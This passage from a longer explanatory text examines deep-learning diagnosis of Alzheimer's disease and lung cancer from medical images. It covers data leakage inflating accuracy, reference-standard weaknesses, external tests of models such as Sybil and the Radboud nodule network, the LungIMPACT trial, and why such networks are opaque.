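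Positron emission tomography (PET) shows activity or chemistry rather than anatomy. A technician injects a radioactive tracer, and a scanner records where it collects. The tracer fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG) behaves like sugar, so an FDG-PET scan shows how much glucose the brain's cells take up. In Alzheimer's disease, uptake typically falls in the temporal and parietal regions on both sides, and changes may begin several years before symptoms. *Explainable Vision Transformer with Self-Supervised Learning to Predict Alzheimer's Disease Progression* states that FDG-PET alone is not a definitive marker of the disease.

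Other PET tracers attach to amyloid and tau, the two proteins that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. These scans come closer to showing the disease itself, but many patients cannot easily get them.

### A weaker reference standard

A dermatologist can send a suspicious mole to a pathologist, but pathologists usually examine brain tissue only after death. *A Deep Learning Model to Predict a Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease* (Ding, Sohn and Kawczynski, 2019) described Alzheimer's as still a diagnosis "based on clinical grounds". In many datasets, the reference standard is therefore a doctor's diagnosis, reached from the patient's history and memory tests. That diagnosis can be wrong, particularly because different dementias produce similar symptoms and often occur together.

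A network can score well by repeating the doctors' mistakes, as it can with skin lesions labelled only by a dermatologist's opinion. If 15 of 100 patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's have another disease, a network that classified all 100 correctly would have a recorded sensitivity of 85%, while one that repeated all 15 mistakes would score 100%.

Much of the field relies on one dataset, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Michael Weiner led its launch in 2003 as a public-private partnership to test whether scans, other biological markers and cognitive tests could together measure the progression of mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and early Alzheimer's. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Neuroimaging-Based Brain Disorder Analysis* calls it the best-known public dataset for the disease. It includes MRI and PET scans, genetic data, cognitive tests, and samples of blood and spinal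 fluid. Physicians diagnose the participants after a series of clinical tests.

ADNI let many groups work on the same problem without recruiting their own patients. But its participants joined a research study with standardised scanning, and they do not represent everyone who attends a memory clinic. About 89% of the 2,404 ADNI participants in one later analysis were white. A network trained and tested only on ADNI data may also depend on the study's scanning protocols and how it selected participants.

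### How one patient's slices leak into the test set

Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies that applied CNNs directly to anatomical MRI. They found clear data leakage in six and could not rule it out in another ten, because the papers did not explain their procedures well enough. In the studies without detected leakage, accuracy at separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people ranged from 76% to 91%. All the studies that reported 96% or more on this task had clear or possible leakage.

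The most damaging error occurs when researchers cut three-dimensional scans into flat slices and then divide the slices at random between the training and test sets. Wen and colleagues took 129 usable slices from each scan in their own slice experiments. At that number, 200 people with one scan each would produce 25,800 slices. If a random 80% go into the training set, each person contributes about 103 slices to training and 26 to the test.

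The slices on either side of a test slice are a millimetre away and look almost the same. If the test slice comes from a woman with Alzheimer's, there is a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one of these neighbours is in the training set with the label "Alzheimer's". The network can then classify the test slice correctly by recognising her head, without learning anything about the disease. Splitting by person prevents this by keeping all of a person's slices in the same set. The scans of 160 people supply 20,640 training slices, and those of the other 40 supply 5,160 test slices.

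Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much the split between training and test data affects accuracy. They trained three CNNs on ADNI and on the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS), another public collection. In one experiment they gave the people in OASIS random labels, so there was no disease pattern to learn and a test without data leakage should give about 50% accuracy.

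| Data | Accuracy, split by person | Accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI, 200 people | 66–70% | 95–97% |
| OASIS, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
| OASIS, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| OASIS, 200 people, random labels | 49–53% | 94–96% |

With leakage, the networks appeared to diagnose a disease even from meaningless labels. Splitting the data by person gave a worse result on the smaller dataset than on the larger one, while splitting by slice gave a slightly better result. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily, so better training might have raised the scores for the split by person and narrowed the gap. They also checked a result published by Hon and Khan, who had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people from OASIS and whose code supported the suspicion that they had split by slice. The same type of network reached only 66% when Yagis and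 colleagues split the data by person.

Leakage can also happen with whole scans. Many ADNI participants were scanned at several visits. If a person's first scan is in the training set and the second is in the test set, the network is again tested on a patient it was trained on. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bäckström and colleagues in which this mistake raised accuracy by 8 percentage points.

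Researchers can leak data in less obvious ways too. If they make rotated or shifted copies of the images before dividing the data, copies of one image can end up in both the training and test sets. If they pretrain a network to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people and then adapt it to MCI, the second task's test set may include some of the healthy people from the first. Some researchers also use the test set to choose the learning rate or other settings.

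The problem has persisted despite these warnings. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reported that only two of the 44 studies it examined met all three of its standards for credible results. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that about 31% of the studies it reviewed used slices or patches, and that few of those that used CNNs reported splitting the data by participant.

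### A controlled comparison

Wen and colleagues also built and compared several CNNs under the same conditions. One analysed the whole brain in three dimensions, another a cube around each hippocampus, a third approach combined 36 networks that each handled one block of the brain, and a fourth used flat slices. The researchers set aside 100 healthy people and 100 Alzheimer's patients from ADNI and did not test the networks on them until peer review was over. They also tested the networks on OASIS and on the Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL), which recruits and scans people in much the same way as ADNI.

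For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), an older and much simpler method. It multiplies the density of grey matter at each voxel by a learned weight, adds up the results, and classifies the scan by whether the total is above a cut-off.

The table gives balanced accuracy for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, after training on each ADNI participant's first scan. A careless study might have reported the scores in the validation column.

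| Method | Validation | ADNI test | AIBL | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, whole brain | 82% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| CNN, hippocampus | 88% | 89% | 84% | 69% |
| CNNs, 36 blocks | 81% | 81% | 81% | 64% |
| CNN, slices | 79% | 76% | 76% | 65% |
| CNN, slices, with deliberate leakage | 100% | 75% | 80% | 68% |
| Linear SVM | 88% | 88% | 88% | 70% |

Deliberate leakage gave one network a perfect validation score, but that network performed only about as well on new patients as the slice network trained without leakage.

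No CNN clearly beat the SVM. This matters for the debate about opacity because the SVM's score is a sum, and anyone can look up how much each voxel contributed to it. On these data, a hospital that chose the more opaque method would have seen no clear gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues thought more sophisticated CNNs or larger datasets might change the result.

All the methods did much worse on OASIS. Besides the networks' weaknesses, part of the reason may be that the two datasets labelled patients differently. OASIS counted anyone who scored above zero on a dementia rating scale as an Alzheimer's patient, including people whom ADNI would have placed in the MCI group. Of the 78 people labelled as patients, 56 had the lowest score above zero.

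Predicting which people with MCI would develop Alzheimer's within three years was harder. The CNNs reached 69% to 74% on the ADNI test set and 44% to 64% on AIBL, where guessing would give 50%. The AIBL figures are imprecise because only 33 people were suitable for this test, and those people were also older than their counterparts in ADNI. Even so, the results give little reason to expect that a network tuned on ADNI could make this prediction in an ordinary clinic.

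### PET scans and other causes of dementia

Ding and colleagues attempted a similar prediction with FDG-PET. They trained Inception v3, the network Esteva's group had used for skin lesions, to predict each person's final diagnosis from an earlier scan. Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep learning algorithm helps earlier Alzheimer's disease prediction* reports that the study used 2,109 scans from 1,002 ADNI participants and an independent test set of 40 patients. The network had a specificity of 82% at a threshold that caught every patient who later received an Alzheimer's diagnosis. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* adds that the scans were taken an average of 75.8 months (just over six years) before the final diagnosis.

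The result is promising, but the sample was small. Only some of the 40 patients developed Alzheimer's, so the true miss rate could be considerable despite the measured sensitivity of 100%. According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the researchers trained the algorithm on 90% of the ADNI images and held out the rest. Many participants had more than one scan, so the test on independent patients is more convincing than the one on the held-out images. Jae Ho Sohn, one of the researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence can detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans* (2019) that the algorithm needed validation in a larger and more diverse group, ideally from several continents.

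Later FDG-PET studies have often reported even better figures. *SPECT and PET imaging of Alzheimer's disease revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 36 studies with a pooled AUC of 0.98 for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The meta-analysis stressed the differences between the studies and the need for external tests.

In 2020 Qiu and colleagues published some of the strongest external results for MRI. They trained a network on 417 people from ADNI and tested it on three other datasets. *Machine Learning and Novel Biomarkers for the Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* gives AUCs of 0.996 on ADNI, 0.974 on AIBL, 0.954 on data from the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) and 0.876 on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running community study in Massachusetts. The system outperformed 11 practising neurologists.

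*Interpretable machine learning for dementia* explains that the best version received each person's age, gender and score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) as well as the scans. The MMSE is a short test of memory and thinking with a maximum of 30 points. In the ADNI data that Wen and colleagues used, healthy people averaged 29.1 and Alzheimer's patients 23.2, so the score alone separates the groups to a large extent. Doctors also use such tests to make the diagnosis, so the input contains some of the evidence behind the label. The system could still be useful to a doctor, who would have the test score anyway, but the AUCs are a weaker measure of what a CNN can detect in MRI.

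Clinicians also need to know which dementia a patient has. In *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* (2022), Qiu and colleagues extended their approach to dementias other than Alzheimer's. In *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* (2024), Xue, Kowshik and colleagues estimated a separate probability for each of ten causes of dementia, including vascular disease, Lewy body dementia and psychiatric conditions. They used data on 51,269 people from nine datasets. Their model, a transformer rather than a pure CNN, combines scans with medical history, medication and cognitive tests, and can still produce a result when some of these are missing.

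The model's AUC for the ten causes was 0.96 when the researchers pooled all the decisions and 0.91 when they gave each cause equal weight. It did worse on precision, also called positive predictive value. The area under the precision–recall curve, which falls when many of the flagged patients do not have the condition, was 0.70 with pooling and 0.36 with equal weights. The model therefore performed poorly on some of the rarer causes. All these figures come from NACC patients held out of training, not from external tests.

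The external tests covered the simpler task of sorting people into normal cognition, MCI and dementia. The model's average AUC was 0.91 on ADNI, which lacked about 69% of the NACC features, and 0.68 on Framingham, which lacked 94%.

Xue and colleagues also reported that assistance from the model improved neurologists' AUC by 26% on average. However, the 12 neurologists rated 100 cases without using the model, and the researchers then averaged their confidence scores with the model's probabilities. The improvement shows that the two sources contained complementary information. It does not show how neurologists would react to the model's answers, and in particular whether they would follow wrong ones.

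The study did address the weakness of clinical labels. The model gave higher probabilities of Alzheimer's to people with positive amyloid or tau scans and, among those who had died, to people with more advanced Alzheimer's changes at autopsy. These comparisons are better evidence that a model has detected the disease than agreement with a clinic's diagnosis is.

New populations remain a difficulty in more recent work. *Advances in artificial intelligence for brain imaging and computer-aided diagnosis*, which covers work up to 2026, describes a test of an MRI-based dementia score on 8,834 images from four collections, including ADNI, AIBL and OASIS. It concludes that performance outside the training data still varies with recruitment, demographics and labels, and that the field needs outcomes confirmed by biomarkers. MRI can also carry information about age and the scanning site. Tinauer,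 Heber and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* that features outside the brain could be crucial to a network's decisions, which is one reason to remove the skull from the images first.

### Different accuracy for women and men

A single accuracy figure can also hide differences within one dataset. Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, trained a CNN on 432 people from ADNI, with equal numbers of women and men and closely matched ages. They divided the data by person and repeated the experiment with ten random splits and five training runs for each. Averaged over the 50 networks, the results were:

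| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.8% | 71.1% |
| Specificity | 91.4% | 87.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.6% | 79.1% |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The networks missed about 29 of every 100 men and 16 of every 100 women with Alzheimer's. A separate threshold for men would probably not solve this, because their lower AUC for men means they were worse at distinguishing men with the disease from men without it. The 50 networks used data from many of the same patients, so their results are not independent and the size of the gap is less certain than it looks.

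Unequal numbers in the training data cannot explain the gap, since the researchers had balanced them. The women's symptoms were not clearly more severe either, as their scores on three clinical scales were similar to the men's. But their brains may still have differed. *Considerations in Alzheimer's Disease in Women* reports that women tend to do better on verbal tests, which may mask early decline and delay diagnosis. *Relationship of sex differences in cortical thickness and memory* found that, in ADNI, the outer layer of the brain thinned more sharply in women than in men between MCI and dementia. If women have more visible damage by the time they are diagnosed, their scans would be easier to classify. Neither paper tested this explanation on a CNN.

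### What clinics use instead

Regulators have cleared several brain-imaging programs for use in dementia, but most of these only measure the brain, and a doctor makes the diagnosis. NeuroQuant, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared in 2006, outlines structures such as the hippocampus on an MRI scan, calculates their volumes and compares them with those of healthy people of the same age and sex. Icobrain dm, from the Belgian company icometrix, works in a similar way. A report might put a patient's hippocampus at the 3rd percentile, meaning that about 97% of comparable healthy people have a larger one.

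A report that the hippocampus is small is easier to check than a probability of Alzheimer's. Even if a CNN draws the outline of the hippocampus, a radiologist can lay it over the scan and see whether it follows the edge. She must still decide what the small volume means, but she can use the patient's history to do so.

One exception is Darmiyan's BrainSee, which the FDA authorised in January 2024. It combines MRI with cognitive test scores to estimate how likely a person with memory-related MCI is to progress to Alzheimer's dementia within five years. It outputs a risk score, so the radiologist has no outline to compare with the scan.

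Blood tests have changed the diagnosis of Alzheimer's more than any of these products. In 2024 Xue and colleagues described the use of accurate blood markers in clinics as an area of active research. In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test to help diagnose the disease, Fujirebio's Lumipulse, for people aged 55 and over with symptoms. It measures the ratio of a form of tau to a form of amyloid in the blood, which indicates whether the brain is likely to contain amyloid plaques. In October 2025 the agency cleared a second test, from Roche, to help primary care doctors rule out the disease.

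For a patient with memory problems, such a test provides more direct evidence of Alzheimer's than a network that infers the disease from brain shrinkage. It also helps doctors decide on treatment, because drugs that remove amyloid are suitable only for people who have it. These advantages weaken the case for the classifier that most researchers have tried to build, which uses MRI scans to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people.

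Doctors still need scans as well as blood tests. Some blood test results are inconclusive, and a positive one doesn't prove that amyloid is causing the symptoms, since older people can have plaques without dementia or have another brain disease as well. Doctors use MRI to look for strokes, tumours and bleeding. They also need it to monitor patients on amyloid-removing drugs, which can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. Xue and colleagues note that this risk can be higher in patients who also have vascular disease.

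Researchers have begun to use models to estimate, from other data, whether a person's amyloid and tau PET scans would be positive. *Multimodal AI for Biomarker and Etiological Assessment of Dementias* (Kolachalama, 2025) describes such models from the laboratory behind Xue's study. A PET result is a firmer reference standard than a clinical diagnosis, but researchers now have to show that such a model adds something to the results of a blood test.

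## Networks that find lung cancer in chest scans

Lung cancer kills more people worldwide than any other cancer, partly because it rarely causes symptoms early on. Florian Fintelmann, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, says in MIT News' *MIT researchers develop an AI model that can detect future lung cancer* that five-year survival is close to 70% if doctors find the disease early and just under 10% if they find it at an advanced stage.

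A pathologist can confirm lung cancer from a tissue sample, so researchers have a firmer reference standard than they do for Alzheimer's disease. But as with moles, doctors take samples only from growths that worry them. Researchers usually count the other growths as benign if they stay the same size or the patient remains free of cancer for some years.

### Screening and the cost of false alarms

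Doctors screen for lung cancer with low-dose computed tomography (LDCT), a chest CT that uses less radiation than a standard one. The dose is about 1.5 millisieverts, roughly half of what a person in the United States receives from natural sources in a year. US guidelines recommend screening for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked at least 20 pack-years (the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years) and either still smoke or quit within the past 15 years.

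*Deep Learning Algorithms for Diagnosis of Lung Cancer* summarises the two main trials of screening with low-dose CT (LDCT). In the US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), LDCT reduced deaths from lung cancer by 20% compared with chest X-rays. In the Dutch–Belgian NELSON trial, it reduced them by 26% in men and by up to 61% in the much smaller group of women, compared with no screening. Even so, only about 20% of eligible Americans are screened, according to CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening risk prediction*.

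Radiologists reading these scans look for nodules, which are small round or oval growths. Most are harmless and come from healed infections or inhaled irritants. A nodule is more suspicious if it is large, is growing or has a spiky (spiculated) edge. Radiologists also note whether it is solid or partly hazy (subsolid). In the United States, they use these features and the Lung-RADS scheme to assign a category that determines the follow-up.

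A false alarm may lead to months of worry before a repeat scan, to a needle biopsy that can collapse a lung, or to surgery to remove harmless tissue. False alarms are hard to avoid because benign nodules are much more common than malignant ones. *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes pooled data from three European screening trials with 7,614 benign nodules and 180 malignant ones, or 42 to one. A test that wrongly flagged a tenth of the benign nodules would raise 761 false alarms and find at most 180 cancers.

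### Three different tasks

Researchers have trained networks to find nodules, to estimate whether a particular nodule is malignant, and to predict from the whole scan whether a person will develop lung cancer. A radiologist can check different things in each case:

| Task | Output | What the radiologist can check | What she cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nodules | Marks on the scan | Whether there is a nodule at each mark | Whether the network missed any, unless she reads the whole scan |
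| Judging a nodule | A malignancy score | The nodule's size, edge, density and growth | How the network arrived at the score |
| Predicting future cancer | A risk for each of the coming years | Any nodule that is already visible | A high score when no nodule is visible |

*Artificial intelligence with deep learning in nuclear medicine and radiology* describes LUNA16, a 2016 competition to find nodules in 888 CT scans. Marks made by four radiologists served as the reference standard. Most entries worked in two stages. In the first, a network, often a U-Net (a CNN that labels every pixel instead of the whole image), proposed candidate nodules, many of them false. The second stage removed as many of the false candidates as possible.

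### Google's system of 2019

In *End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning*, Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues (2019) combined the search for suspicious regions with a prediction of cancer. Ridley describes three CNNs in *Google AI accurately assesses CT lung screening scans*. One analysed the entire scan in three dimensions, another located regions that might contain cancer, and the third combined their outputs into a risk score. The third could also use regions from the patient's earlier scans.

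The researchers used 42,290 scans from 14,851 NLST participants, of whom 578 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within the one-year follow-up. They split the data by patient (70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing), which avoids the leakage that inflated many of the Alzheimer's results. The AUC was 0.944 on 6,716 test cases. It was similar on 1,139 cases from a US medical centre, though only 27 of those had cancer.

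Six radiologists with an average of eight years' experience then read some of the test scans. When they had only the current scan, the system outperformed all six, with absolute reductions of 11% in false positives and 5% in false negatives. When they could also see a scan from the previous year, the system and the radiologists performed about equally well. The second comparison is closer to normal practice, because after their first visit most participants in a regular screening programme have an earlier scan, which shows whether a nodule has grown.

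Ridley also reports how the system compared with the trial's original readers, whose performance the researchers estimated by applying Lung-RADS criteria retrospectively. For cancer within one year, the system had a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 95.0%, against 77.9% and 90.1% for the readers. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant. Among 1,000 people without cancer, the system would raise about 50 false alarms and the readers about 99. The Google group later studied AI as an assistant to radiologists, in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

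### Sybil

Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) designed Sybil to predict a person's risk of lung cancer over the next six years from a single LDCT scan. Sybil does not need the person's age or smoking history, and a radiologist does not have to mark the scan first.

*Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes Sybil's architecture. A three-dimensional version of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer CNN, turns the scan into a grid of features. Sybil then summarises the grid in two ways. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each feature in the grid. Attention computes a weight for each location and takes a weighted average.

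Suppose a feature has the values 0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 in three parts of the lung, and the attention weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Max pooling gives 3.0, while attention gives 0.02 + 2.4 + 0.01 = 2.43. The network uses both summaries to calculate the risk.

Sybil's developers trained the attention weights partly on radiologists' marks. According to the code's documentation, GitHub's *Sybil*, two thoracic radiologists drew boxes around suspicious lesions in the scans of all NLST participants who developed cancer within a year. They knew where the cancers had been found, and they marked those places even if the earlier scan showed nothing typical of cancer. During training, attention outside the boxes increased the loss. If a box covered only the middle part of the lung in the example, training would lower the other two weights.

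Users can display the attention weights as a map over the scan. But the map leaves out the max-pooling half of the calculation, and it tends to highlight nodules partly because the developers trained the network to highlight them.

The network calculates a base risk and adds an amount for each year:

risk by year i = base risk + O₁ + O₂ + … + Oᵢ

No O can be negative, so the cumulative risk never falls. Yee, in *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk*, describes a 54-year-old heavy smoker with a 1.5 cm subsolid nodule in his right lung. Sybil estimated his risk by the end of years one to six at 13.1%, 20.2%, 20.7%, 23.6%, 24.8% and 31.2%. The attention map highlighted the nodule, which a radiologist could examine for herself. Two years later the nodule had grown to 2 cm, and doctors diagnosed cancer.

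Sybil's developers trained it on more than 28,000 NLST scans and tested it on three sets of data:

| Test data | Scans | AUC for cancer within one year (95% confidence interval) | Concordance index over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLST, held out of training | 6,282 | 0.92 (0.88–0.95) | 0.75 |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 8,821 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | 0.81 |
| Chang Gung Memorial Hospital, Taiwan | 12,280 | 0.94 (0.91–1.00) | 0.80 |

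The concordance index resembles the AUC but takes time into account. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the person who developed cancer sooner had the higher score.

The results from the two hospitals are stronger evidence than those from the NLST, because the NLST also supplied the training data. The Taiwanese result was particularly encouraging because the NLST enrolled only smokers, while some of the Taiwanese patients had never smoked. However, 92% of the US participants were white, according to Massachusetts General Hospital (2023).

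### Sybil's external tests in 2025

Mikhael and colleagues released Sybil's code, so other researchers could test the model on their own patients. Behrman (2025), in *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*, reports a test on 2,092 first scans from a screening programme at the University of Illinois Chicago, where 62% of participants were Black and 16% white. Sixty-eight participants developed lung cancer. The AUC was 0.94 for cancer within one year and fell steadily to 0.79 for cancer within six years. The results held up among Black participants and when the researchers excluded cancers diagnosed within three months of the scan.

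This is good evidence that Sybil's accuracy is not limited to white patients, though 68 cancers are too few to reveal small differences between groups. The investigators presented the results at a conference. They belong to a consortium that promotes Sybil's use with support from the drug company AstraZeneca.

Lee, Chae and colleagues, in *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, tested Sybil on 18,057 people aged 50 to 80 who had attended a Korean health-check centre. Many East Asians have such scans whether or not they smoke. Only 92 people, or 0.5%, developed lung cancer within six years. The overall AUC was 0.91 for one-year risk and 0.74 for six-year risk. The researchers also separated cancers that were already visible on the first scan from those that appeared later:

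| Group | People | Cancers | AUC, visible cancers | AUC, future cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy smokers (at least 20 pack-years) | 2,848 | 24 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Never-smokers and light smokers | 9,943 | 41 | 0.89 | 0.56 |

Sybil was therefore good at recognising cancers that a radiologist might also see, but much worse at predicting those that were not yet visible. Its AUC of 0.56 among never-smokers and light smokers is only slightly better than guessing. In Hall (2025), *Can Deep Learning Enhance Low-Dose Chest CT Assessment of Lung Cancer Risk?*, Lee's group suggests that this is because Sybil was trained on heavy smokers, whereas lung cancers in never-smokers more often begin as subsolid nodules. All four AUCs are imprecise because there were so few cancers in each group.

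A second Korean study, of more than 21,000 people, was more favourable. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Predict Future Lung Cancer Risk from a Single CT Scan?* reports AUCs for never-smokers of 0.86 at one year and 0.79 at six. The six-year figure may still be compatible with the 0.56, because it would be higher if it included cancers that were visible on the first scan.

Sybil did considerably worse in a hospital cohort of patients who all had persistent nodules. *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules* (2025) reports a one-year AUC of 0.67. The median one-year risk score was 3.1% for patients who proved to have cancer and 1.1% for the others. Many of the scans used contrast dye, unlike those in Sybil's training data, but excluding them raised the AUC only to 0.68. A more likely reason is that every patient had a nodule. In a screening population, a network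 can raise its AUC by giving people with nodules higher scores than people with clear lungs.

### A high score on a clear scan

Sybil's developers think one of its main attractions is its ability to predict cancers that nobody can see yet. Lecia Sequist, an oncologist who worked on it, said that it detected patterns of risk "not visible to the human eye". Jeremy Wohlwend, another developer, told MIT News that it had some ability to predict which lung would develop cancer even when the researchers could not see where the cancer was.

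A radiologist who receives a high score for such a scan has no nodule to compare it with. The attention map may not help either. In the Korean health-check study, it did not reliably show where future tumours would appear. Lee and colleagues called this "a limitation of attention-based explanations".

A follow-up scan won't settle the question quickly. Suppose a person with clear lungs receives a six-year risk of 10%. If the score is well calibrated, nine out of ten people with that score will not develop cancer within six years, so another clear scan a year later is no evidence that the score was wrong. Researchers can check the model's calibration by following many people, but the radiologist still would not know whether this particular score came from early changes in the lung or from something irrelevant.

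Factors unrelated to cancer may affect Sybil's scores. *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction* cites evidence that the scores change with slice thickness and with the software setting that controls image sharpness. Sobieski and colleagues edited scans to see what altered the score and found that Sybil could also react to artefacts with no medical meaning.

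A score that a radiologist can't confirm by eye may still be useful, since a system that only repeated what she could see would add little. Its value depends on how much Sybil adds in these cases and what doctors do with the result. An AUC of 0.70 for future cancers in heavy smokers is useful but modest. Mary Pasquinelli, who led the Chicago test, suggested using the scores to decide how soon a person should have another scan. A score that is too high would then lead to an unnecessary scan, which is much less harmful than an unnecessary biopsy, but if the score is too low, the next scan may come too late.

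### The Radboud nodule model

Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands built a network to estimate whether a nodule is malignant, and trained it on 16,077 NLST nodules, of which 1,249 were malignant. It uses one CNN for two-dimensional slices through the nodule and another for the three-dimensional block around it. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* reported in 2021 that the network performed about as well as thoracic radiologists.

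In 2025 Noa Antonissen and colleagues published a larger external test in the journal *Radiology*, using the pooled European data mentioned earlier. They compared the network with PanCan, a formula that calculates risk from facts about the patient and the nodule. Its inputs, each of which a doctor can check, include family history, emphysema, the number of nodules and whether the nodule is spiculated or in an upper lobe.

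| Nodules | Cancers included | Radboud network, AUC | PanCan, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Diagnosed within one year | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All | All diagnosed during screening | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 5–15 mm | Diagnosed within one year | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5–15 mm | All diagnosed during screening | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Benign and malignant matched for size | All | 0.79 | 0.60 |

There was little difference across all nodules, presumably because size alone separates many cancers from harmless nodules. The network's advantage was clearest when the researchers matched malignant nodules with benign ones of the same size. It must have used something other than size there, but the score does not show what. Antonissen said that AI takes account of factors "that we might not even see on the CT scan".

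The researchers then set each method's threshold so that it caught every cancer diagnosed within a year. The network classified 68.1% of benign cases as low risk, compared with 47.4% for PanCan. It therefore produced 319 false alarms per 1,000 benign cases, 39% fewer than PanCan's 526.

Radboudumc's own news item, *AI supports lung cancer screening*, says the network still detected all cancers, but the 100% sensitivity applies only to cancers diagnosed within one year. The researchers also chose the threshold after they knew which nodules were malignant, so a clinic using the network could miss some cancers.

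RSNA's press release includes examples selected to show the network doing better than PanCan. One was a 9.7 mm nodule in a 74-year-old man, which turned out to be cancer. PanCan put the risk at 3.2% and the network put it at 32.3%. A doctor could see why the PanCan score was so low: the man had no emphysema or family history of lung cancer, and the nodule was neither spiculated nor in an upper lobe. Another example was a benign 19 mm nodule in a 50-year-old woman, which PanCan scored at 32.7% and the network at 4.7%.

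PanCan is less accurate than the opaque network for nodules of 5 to 15 mm, whereas the simple classifier for Alzheimer's scans matched the CNNs. A hospital that preferred PanCan because doctors can see how it reaches its results would have to accept more false alarms. Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing between accuracy and transparency by building nodule networks that also report features such as spiculation.

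### Chest X-rays and the LungIMPACT trial

A general practitioner worried about a patient's persistent cough will usually request a chest X-ray before a CT scan. X-rays are cheap and quick, but they flatten the chest into a single image, so ribs, blood vessels or the heart can hide a tumour. Several companies sell software that flags suspicious X-rays. One product, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, can move abnormal images to the front of the radiologist's queue.

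LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of qXR in five NHS trusts, tested whether AI prioritisation of chest X-rays helps patients. It covered X-rays that general practitioners requested between July 2023 and December 2024. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found no significant benefit. ReachMD's *AI Chest X-Ray Prioritization Did Not Shorten Lung Cancer Pathway* (2026) gives a median time to CT of 53 days both with and without AI prioritisation. The times to diagnosis and treatment and the stage of the cancers were also similar.

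Radiologists did report the X-rays sooner in the AI group. But the trial did not change the rest of the care pathway, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study. Patients still had to wait for referrals, scans and appointments, so earlier reports did not lead to earlier treatment. Woznitza and colleagues concluded that hospitals should not use AI to prioritise X-rays in this setting.

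The trial's conclusion is about the order in which radiologists read the images. It does not show that qXR is inaccurate, or that software cannot help radiologists notice tumours they would otherwise miss. Veeva's *Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung* describes a Glasgow study of an earlier step, which examines how long it takes to decide whether a patient with a suspicious X-ray needs a CT scan.

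LungIMPACT also gives reason for caution about the CT networks. The studies of Sybil and the Radboud model measured how well scores matched later diagnoses, but not whether patients did better when doctors used them. Pasquinelli and Antonissen said in 2025 that their models still needed prospective trials.

### Products in use and what they display

The FDA has cleared software that finds lung nodules and software that scores them. In 2016 it cleared ClearRead CT, from the US company Riverain Technologies. The software suppresses blood vessels in a copy of the scan and marks possible nodules, which the radiologist can then locate on the original. In 2021 the FDA cleared Virtual Nodule Clinic, from the British company Optellum. It displays a score from 1 to 10 that reflects the likelihood of cancer in a nodule the clinician selects. The clinician can examine the nodule but cannot tell from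 the score which features raised or lowered it.

qXR, which analyses chest X-rays, is a Class IIb medical device, one class below DERM. It reports whether an image contains features that suggest lung cancer or another condition.

Sybil is open-source software, so anyone can download it and calculate a score, but open-source release is not regulatory clearance for use in patients. By default, Sybil returns only the risk scores, and users have to request the attention map separately.

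## What makes a diagnostic network opaque

A network is opaque when people who can inspect every number in it still cannot say why it gave a particular answer for a particular image. For example, anyone can download Sybil and look at its numbers, but reading them does not reveal, in terms a radiologist would recognise, why one clear scan gets a high risk score and another a low one.

In one sense, a network's score can always be explained. A network returns 0.82 for a mole because its weights, combined layer by layer with the pixel values, produce that number. Anyone with the weights and enough time could repeat the calculation. But a dermatologist wants to know whether the score depended on the mole's ragged border, its colour or a ruler lying next to it. A ruler would be a bad reason for a diagnosis, but knowing that the score depended on it would still help her, because she could see the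 ruler in the photograph and discount the score.

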